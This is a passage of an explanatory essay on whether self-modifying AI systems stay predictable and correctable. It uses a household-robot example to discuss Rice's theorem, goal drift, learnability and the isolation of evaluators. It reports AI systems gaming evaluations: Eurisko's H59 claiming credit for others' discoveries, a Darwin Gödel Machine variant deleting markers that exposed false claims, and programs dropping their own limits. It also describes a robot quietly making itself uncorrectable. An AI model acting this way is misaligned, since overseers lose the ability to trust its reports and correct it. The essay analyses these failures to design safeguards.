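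Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents build and accept unsafe tools. Across eight language models, agents used their own tools unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases, either because the tool had a weakness or because the agent skipped a necessary check. When agents had to decide whether to adopt software with hidden malicious code, the most cautious model refused only 7.28% of the time. Explicitly telling it to look for danger raised this rate to 69.0%. These tests show that an agent that collects tools is exposed to risk, but the researchers did not compare the same agent before and after a series of revisions.

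Most of this is not evidence about recursion. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three forms of improvement. In local improvement, a system revises its behaviour within one episode but does not keep the change. In persistent adaptation, it carries the change into later episodes. In recursive development, it changes the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future changes.

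The household robot could do any of these. Putting the vacuum away when someone frowns, then forgetting the frown by morning, is local improvement. Adding 2 to its weight on quiet is persistent adaptation. Doubling the amount it will add next time is recursive development. Gong and colleagues stress that these are not levels of intelligence, and a very capable system may keep nothing from one task to the next.

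Shao and colleagues' agents are a case of persistent adaptation because their procedures for updating themselves did not change, so their refusal rates fell without any recursion. Roesner and Kohno's experiment with Hyperagents is more direct evidence about recursive development because Hyperagents changes its own procedure, although the experiment concerns one kind of fault that they introduced deliberately. Pu and colleagues find that studies of reused improvement procedures focus more on gains in ability than on whether safety constraints survive. For example, the transfer test for Hyperagents measured how well the meta agents could improve a grader, so a meta agent that had learned to skip security checks could have done just as well.

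Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These figures come from ratings Anthropic made with its own models. It also said that Claude was not fully autonomous on any part of the work it measured.

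## What can be predicted about a robot that changes its own rules

A neighbour of the household robot could ask about four different things: its next act (will it vacuum tonight?), its goals (will it still aim for a tidy house after a hundred revisions?), an outcome (will the living room be tidy on Saturday?), or a property that never changes (will it always stay on its own side of the fence?).

A robot's next act is usually the easiest to predict. Anyone who has its program, its memory and the input its sensors are about to receive can run a copy and see what the copy does. The robot cannot fully predict itself this way. Yampolskiy points out that a system would need all its memory to model itself and would have none left to record the result. An outside computer can have more memory, but it still needs next week's sensor input, such as frowns, to predict next week's acts. Sloman argued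 that without such input, a design explains what the robot can do but not when it will do it.

To predict that the robot will never cross the fence, we need a proof or a physical barrier that covers every act the robot could take, but we don't need to forecast any particular act.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given property. His theorem covers any property of what a program does, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Checks on each new version of the robot before it runs therefore can't rely on a test that works on every program.

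The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no test can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. If such a test existed, someone could write a program that applied the test to itself and then did the opposite of what the test predicted. Now suppose a manufacturer had a checker that could tell, for every robot program, whether the robot would ever cross the fence. For any program P, the manufacturer could write a robot program that runs P internally and then drives across the fence. This robot would cross if and only if P finished, so the checker could be used to tell whether P finishes, which Turing showed is impossible for every P.

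The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which a checker can determine by counting them. A checker can also confirm that the household robot's code contains no command to the motor that opens the gate.

The theorem also concerns all programs taken together, but many individual programs are easy to check. Yampolskiy notes that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid the problem. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building every system from a finite set of operations that people have proved acceptable, instead of trying to align an arbitrary system afterwards.

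Suppose the household robot can only drive to a point by a route inside the fence, lift a light object, or wait. Each operation leaves the robot inside the fence if it started there, so any sequence of them does too. This includes sequences the robot later writes for itself, so nobody has to predict which ones it will write. But the robot can never do anything that needs a fourth operation. The proof also relies on an accurate map of the fence, and "inside the fence" is much easier to define than "good for the owner".

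Melo and colleagues also want every system to stop after a finite number of steps. If the limit on steps is fixed and the possible inputs are few, a checker can run every case. Camera images create far too many cases for this. Stopping also does not make a robot safe, since it could cross the fence in its first minute.

Rice's theorem also allows a checker that accepts only programs it can prove safe. Such a checker would reject some safe programs, much as the robot limited by Löb's theorem had to reject good successors. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real robot has, but this makes little difference in practice because even 300 bits of memory have about $10^{90}$ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

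### Predicting who wins

An outcome can be easier to predict than the acts that lead to it. This point goes back to Vernor Vinge's observation that people cannot foresee what a mind much cleverer than their own would do. A club chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can confidently predict that the grandmaster will win. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the points in their games.

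We can predict that a skilled player will win a game because we know the player's aim and have a long record of their games. A robot that has just rewritten the rule by which it changes has no record under the new rule, and its aim may have changed too. If its aim has changed, the more skilful the robot is, the further the result will be from the forecast. For example, a robot that has come to prefer bare rooms to tidy ones might throw out a cushion or two if it is clumsy, but would empty the house if it is skilful.

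An owner can correctly predict what a robot will achieve without knowing how it will do it. The rules of chess don't allow a grandmaster to win by hiding the opponent's queen, but tidying has no such rules, so a robot might clear the living room by throwing everything over the neighbour's fence. The owner's prediction of a tidy room would be correct, even though the robot had created a problem for the neighbour.

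Forecasting outcomes over a long period therefore requires forecasting the robot's goals. Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem that does this for realistic agents, but only if they foresee the effects of every rewrite. Real robots make mistakes, so the forecast also depends on how those mistakes add up.

### Errors over a hundred revisions

The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from any experiment. Suppose each revision has a 0.99 chance of preserving the goal of a tidy house, independently of the others. The chance that 100 revisions all preserve it is

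$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

To have a 0.99 chance of keeping the goal through all 100, the robot would need a 0.9999 chance at each one.

This result depends heavily on the revisions being independent. Suppose instead that 99 out of 100 change rules always preserve the goal and the other one destroys it at the first revision. If nobody knows which kind of rule the robot has, the first revision again has a 0.99 chance of preserving the goal. But the chance that the goal survives 100 revisions is still 0.99, because a rule that preserves the goal in the first revision will preserve it in all of them.

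The calculation also assumes that a lost goal never comes back. If the owner notices the loss and has a 0.1 chance of restoring the goal at each later revision, the robot will have the goal about 91% of the time in the long run. Being able to correct the robot can therefore matter more than making each revision slightly more reliable.

A goal can also change gradually. Suppose the robot should give quiet a weight of 1, but the weight it uses is off by 0.01. If each revision multiplies the error by a factor $r$, the error after $n$ revisions is $0.01 \times r^n$. In the last column of the table, each revision also adds a new error of 0.01.

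| Factor | Error after 1 revision | Error after 100 | Error after 100, with new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.0105 | 1.3 | 27 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.0095 | 0.00006 | 0.2 |

With a factor of 1.05, the error ends up larger than the weight. With a factor of 0.95, the original error almost vanishes, and a steady supply of new errors never adds up to more than 0.2. After one revision the two cases differ by only 0.001, so a test of that revision would probably not distinguish them.

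How much the robot's error grows or shrinks with each revision depends largely on what it compares the new version with. If it checks the new weight only against the old one, it will carry the old error forward and may add to it, but checking against the owner's reactions gives it a chance to reduce the error each time.

### Goertzel's argument that goals settle down

In 2020, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that a goal might approach a fixed form as it is repeatedly revised. He imagined a machine whose goal is to achieve something good, to create an improved version of this goal in the same spirit, and to fulfil the improved version. His example of something good was a world in which all sentient beings experience growth, joy and choice. Because the improved version also contains the instruction to improve itself, the goals form a series, and Goertzel asked whether its later members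 become almost identical.

In the limit, the goal would create itself as its own successor. Only an infinite goal can do this, because Goertzel requires every version to add something to the one before. Adding another 1 to the front of an endless list of 1s, for example, leaves the list unchanged. Standard set theory excludes structures that contain themselves in this way, but a variant allows them. Goertzel sketched a way to measure the distance between such structures by turning them into fractals, which are shapes with detail at every scale. He thought it plausible that the series of goals would converge by this measure, but he did not prove it.

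He suggests only that goals may stay roughly the same "in spirit" once a machine has already gone through many intelligent revisions. If a machine starts with human-like goals, he knew of no reason to think those goals would not drift radically. He compares the process to drawing a Koch snowflake, which starts as a triangle and gains a smaller triangle on every edge at each stage. The first few stages look very different from one another, but by the hundredth, each stage is nearly identical to the one before.

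The argument holds only if the changes shrink fast enough. If the first revision moves the goal by 1 and each later one moves it half as far as the one before, the total never exceeds 2. If instead the second revision moves it by 1/2, the third by 1/3 and so on, the changes still shrink towards zero, but the total can grow without limit. Even when the goal converges, it may converge to one the owner would hate.

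It also needs a measure of distance that captures what people care about. The snowflake's area approaches 8/5 of the original triangle's, but its outline gets a third longer at every stage and grows without limit. Whether the shape appears to settle therefore depends on which of the two we measure.

The most doubtful assumption is that each version will understand the spirit of the one before. In Goertzel's scheme, the interpretation of "spirit" is part of the goal, so it can change along with the rest of the goal. The household robot might go from wanting a tidy house to wanting an uncluttered one, then a sparse one, then an empty one. Each version could honestly judge that it had kept to the spirit of its predecessor. In terms of the arithmetic, Goertzel assumes a factor below 1, but the clause about spirit doesn't guarantee it.

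### When a robot can still learn

People can correct a robot's drifting goal only if the robot can still learn from them. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) study a conflict they named the "utility–learning tension" in 2025, in which an edit that makes a system more useful now may damage its ability to learn later. They divide a learner into five parts that it might change.

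| Part | In the household robot | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The kinds of rule it can use to predict frowns | Can destroy the guarantee that it will learn |
| Architecture | How its components are connected | The same, if it makes new kinds of rule possible |
| Learning algorithm | How it adjusts a rule after a frown | Cannot restore the guarantee once the range of rules is unlimited |
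| Metacognition | How it decides which edits to try and accept | Can preserve the guarantee by rejecting edits |
| Substrate | The computing system it runs on | Usually none, but a severe limit on memory can destroy the guarantee |

Given enough examples, the learner is guaranteed a high probability of finding a rule almost as good as the best one available to it, whatever kind of examples it meets. The number of examples it needs depends on its capacity, the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way.

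Suppose the robot predicts a frown whenever a noise is above some threshold. This kind of rule has a capacity of 1, because no threshold predicts a frown for the quieter of two noises but not for the louder one. A rule that predicts a frown for noises in any of $k$ separate ranges has a capacity of $2k$. With unlimited ranges, the robot could match any record of frowns perfectly by putting a tiny range around each noise that brought one, but this would not help it predict tomorrow's frowns.

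Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of the whole set of rules the robot could reach through its revisions. A limit on each version is not enough. A robot that considers only one rule at a time has almost no capacity at any moment, but if its revisions can lead to any rule, it can fit past frowns as freely as the robot with unlimited ranges.

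Under one proposal, each edit must meet two conditions. The new version must beat the old one by a set margin on separate test examples, and it must stay within a family of rules fixed beforehand. Suppose each test result could be wrong by up to 3 percentage points and the designers want every accepted edit to bring a real gain of at least 2. An edit must then improve the test result by at least 8 points, because the old and new results could each be off by 3. If the robot currently mispredicts 30% of frowns and the best rule in the family mispredicts 10%, it can accept at most ten edits. The designers can predict this limit without knowing what the edits will be. But the robot will reject many edits that would have helped a little.

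These are worst-case guarantees, and a system without one may still learn well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do much better than this kind of theory predicts. Their proofs also assume that examples come from a source that never changes, but a family with a new baby will start frowning at different noises. The result is about how well the robot predicts frowns, so it can't show that avoiding frowns is a good goal.

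### Good work and fading correction

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) apply the same idea to safety in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They call an agent "teachable" if it can still take in new corrections, limits and goals after any series of edits that its safeguards allow. Their list of changeable parts here has memory and reward in place of architecture and substrate. They argue that current safety methods mostly deal with reward and memory. An agent could make those methods ineffective by changing its representation, its learning algorithm or its way of accepting edits.

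The household robot shows how this could happen while its work stays as good as ever. Suppose its weights again start at 9 for speed and 4 for quiet, and the first frown adds 2 to the weight on quiet. The robot then changes its rule so that each later frown adds half as much as the one before. The weight on quiet rises to 6, 7, 7.5 and 7.75, but it never reaches 8. The weight on speed stays at 9, so the robot will keep vacuuming however often the owner frowns.

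Under the fixed rule, the third frown would have made the robot put the vacuum away. Until then, the two robots tidy in the same way, and both adjust their weights after every frown. An inspector who checked only that the robot was tidying well and still updating itself would find nothing wrong. Under its changed rule, frowns can no longer add up to enough to make this robot put the vacuum away, though it has no wish to resist correction and has not disconnected its frown detector.

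The robot can also learn too narrow a rule from a correction. If the owner frowns at the vacuum during a phone call, it might learn to be quiet during phone calls in that room but still vacuum through conversations everywhere else. Repeating the same test would not reveal the problem.

The experimental evidence for this is thin. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of a small classifier on an artificial task, stopping one when its learning steps added up to 2.40 and letting the other continue to 5.76. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. After both received the same corrections, the first improved by 0.0050 on new examples and the second by 0.0044. That difference is much smaller than the reported spread of more than 0.003 in each result. Neither version edited itself, and they differed only in how long they trained. Wang and colleagues call this a toy example and do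 not present it as evidence about advanced systems. Stronger support comes from earlier research showing that deep neural networks can lose the ability to learn new things as training continues.

Their remedy is to give the agent a fixed set of corrections after an edit and check how far its behaviour changes, including in cases the corrections did not cover. The robot that halves the effect of each frown would fail this test even though it tidies well. They also suggest a "plasticity reserve", some capacity for learning that only corrections can use. This may make the agent worse at its ordinary work, a loss they compare to the distance a driver leaves for braking.

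We can predict that a teachable robot will learn from a correction, but the correction may be wrong. For example, a very teachable household robot would learn just as readily from a guest who frowns at everything.

### Keeping the proposer away from the judge

Many proposed safeguards let the robot change but restrict how it does so. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) combines several of them in a design for personal software assistants. The agent can propose changes to itself, but a separate system decides whether to accept them. That system runs under a different administrator and, where the risk is high, on a different machine. It holds hidden tests, permissions, a record of changes and a way to shut the agent down, none of which the agent can alter. If a permission is missing or the system's evaluation is inconclusive, the agent may not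 go ahead.

If a robot cannot rewrite its evaluator, the standard its changes must meet is predictable. The neighbour would not know what the robot will be like in a year, but could know which tests it must have passed. However, any mistake in the tests stays until a person corrects it. Yampolskiy reports a related concern of the researcher Hugo de Garis, that there is nothing above a system's top level to judge changes to it. If the robot cannot change its top level, people have to judge those changes.

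The evidence for protecting an evaluator and the records it relies on comes mainly from systems that lacked this safeguard. Eurisko's heuristic H59 took credit for other heuristics' discoveries, and a variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that would have exposed its false claims. Pu and colleagues cite research in which the scores used to accept updates rose while correctness, as measured from outside the system, fell. They add that if a system can revise its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may mean only that the criteria have changed. These failures are good reasons to use the safeguard, but they do not show how well a protected evaluator would perform over hundreds of revisions.

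Even a fixed evaluator can make the same errors as the proposer, for example when one language model does both jobs. Suppose one proposal in ten is harmful. If the evaluator misses one in ten of those, and its errors are unrelated to the proposer's, one proposal in a hundred will be harmful and approved. If it makes exactly the same errors as the proposer, it could approve every harmful proposal, which is one in ten overall. Separating the two roles makes errors less likely only to the extent that the evaluator differs from the proposer, and it requires building and running a second system.

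Yang adds a useful check on the proposer. Before each change, the agent must predict its effect on quality, cost and risk, and the separate evaluator then measures the actual effects. If the predictions are often badly wrong, the agent does not understand its own improvement process, and it gets less freedom to propose further changes. The owner would also have a record of how well the robot predicts the effects of its own changes. Yang's paper proposes this check but reports no implementation, so it does not show whether any agent could make such predictions well.

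### Limits on trials and renewed tests

The more changes a robot tries, the more likely it is that a useless one will pass by luck. If each useless change has an independent 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 23% for five changes and over 99% for 100. Limiting the number of trials makes this risk predictable, but the robot may run out of trials before it finds a real improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed a long search, and some ancestors of its best agent scored lower than their own parents.

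Wang and colleagues' bound on the number of accepted edits gives this safeguard some theoretical support. The limit works only if the robot can't alter it, since the self-improving programs that Zelikman and colleagues studied dropped limits written into their own prompts.

Tests and proofs also go out of date. Yampolskiy notes that a proof of safety applies only to the code it was written for, so someone has to prove the code safe again whenever it changes. He suspects that this is easier after a small edit than for a new program. Testing each version lets people predict how it will behave in situations like those tested, but not how the next version will behave.

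Testing 100 revisions at the earlier figure of 3,000 trials per version would take 300,000 trials. At a minute each, one robot would need about 208 days. A designer could run fewer trials after edits that have small effects, but would need some way to recognise those edits.

There is some evidence that repeated tests would catch changes a single test misses. For example, a test of Shao and colleagues' simulated customer-service agent at round 50 would have missed its habit of granting refunds, but a second test at round 60 could have found it. Other faults may escape every test for a long time. Yampolskiy is concerned about errors that do no harm at first but build on one another over many versions until the system fails or misjudges its successors.

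Finding a fault is also easier than repairing it. Yang would keep the last good version so the owner can go back to it. That works only if the fault arose after that version. Pu and colleagues report little evidence so far about repairs that last through later versions.

### Ranked goals with a protected top

Yang's design also ranks the agent's goals in five layers. The top layer is a set of safety rules that the agent can never change. The layers below it are the agent's founding mission, the owner's goal, an aim for improvement that the agent derives from experience, and the current task. A lower layer can make a higher one more specific but cannot override it.

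The household robot's top layer might be to stay inside the fence, and its mission to help keep the house tidy. The owner's goal could be quiet after eight in the evening, the aim for improvement to break fewer cups, and the current task to tidy the shed. The robot could adopt a new aim by itself only if the aim stayed within the higher layers, needed no new permissions, had a measurable result and a limit on time or budget, and could be undone. A routine of clearing clutter wherever the robot saw any would not meet these conditions, because it would send the robot over the fence to the neighbour's porch.

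This arrangement comes closest to making a property of the robot permanent while leaving most of its goals open to change. But it directly protects only the wording of the top layer. If the robot uses a map that it can redraw to judge what is "inside the fence", it could leave the garden without breaking the rule as it understands it. The designers would have to protect the map as well, or rely on a fence that the robot cannot climb. A rule against harming anyone would be much harder to secure this way, because so much of what the robot learns affects what it counts as harm.

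Yang gives no test results for the layers. Yampolskiy leaves open whether a self-improving system must keep some of its code, such as its goals, unchanged from one version to the next. He thinks a system that becomes more rational is likely to remove constraints its designers programmed into it. This is a reason to enforce the top layer from outside the system.

A protected rule also stays in force when it is wrong. If the robot's top layer forbids it to leave the garden, anyone who has read that layer can predict that the robot will stay there even if the owner's elderly father falls on the pavement beyond the gate.
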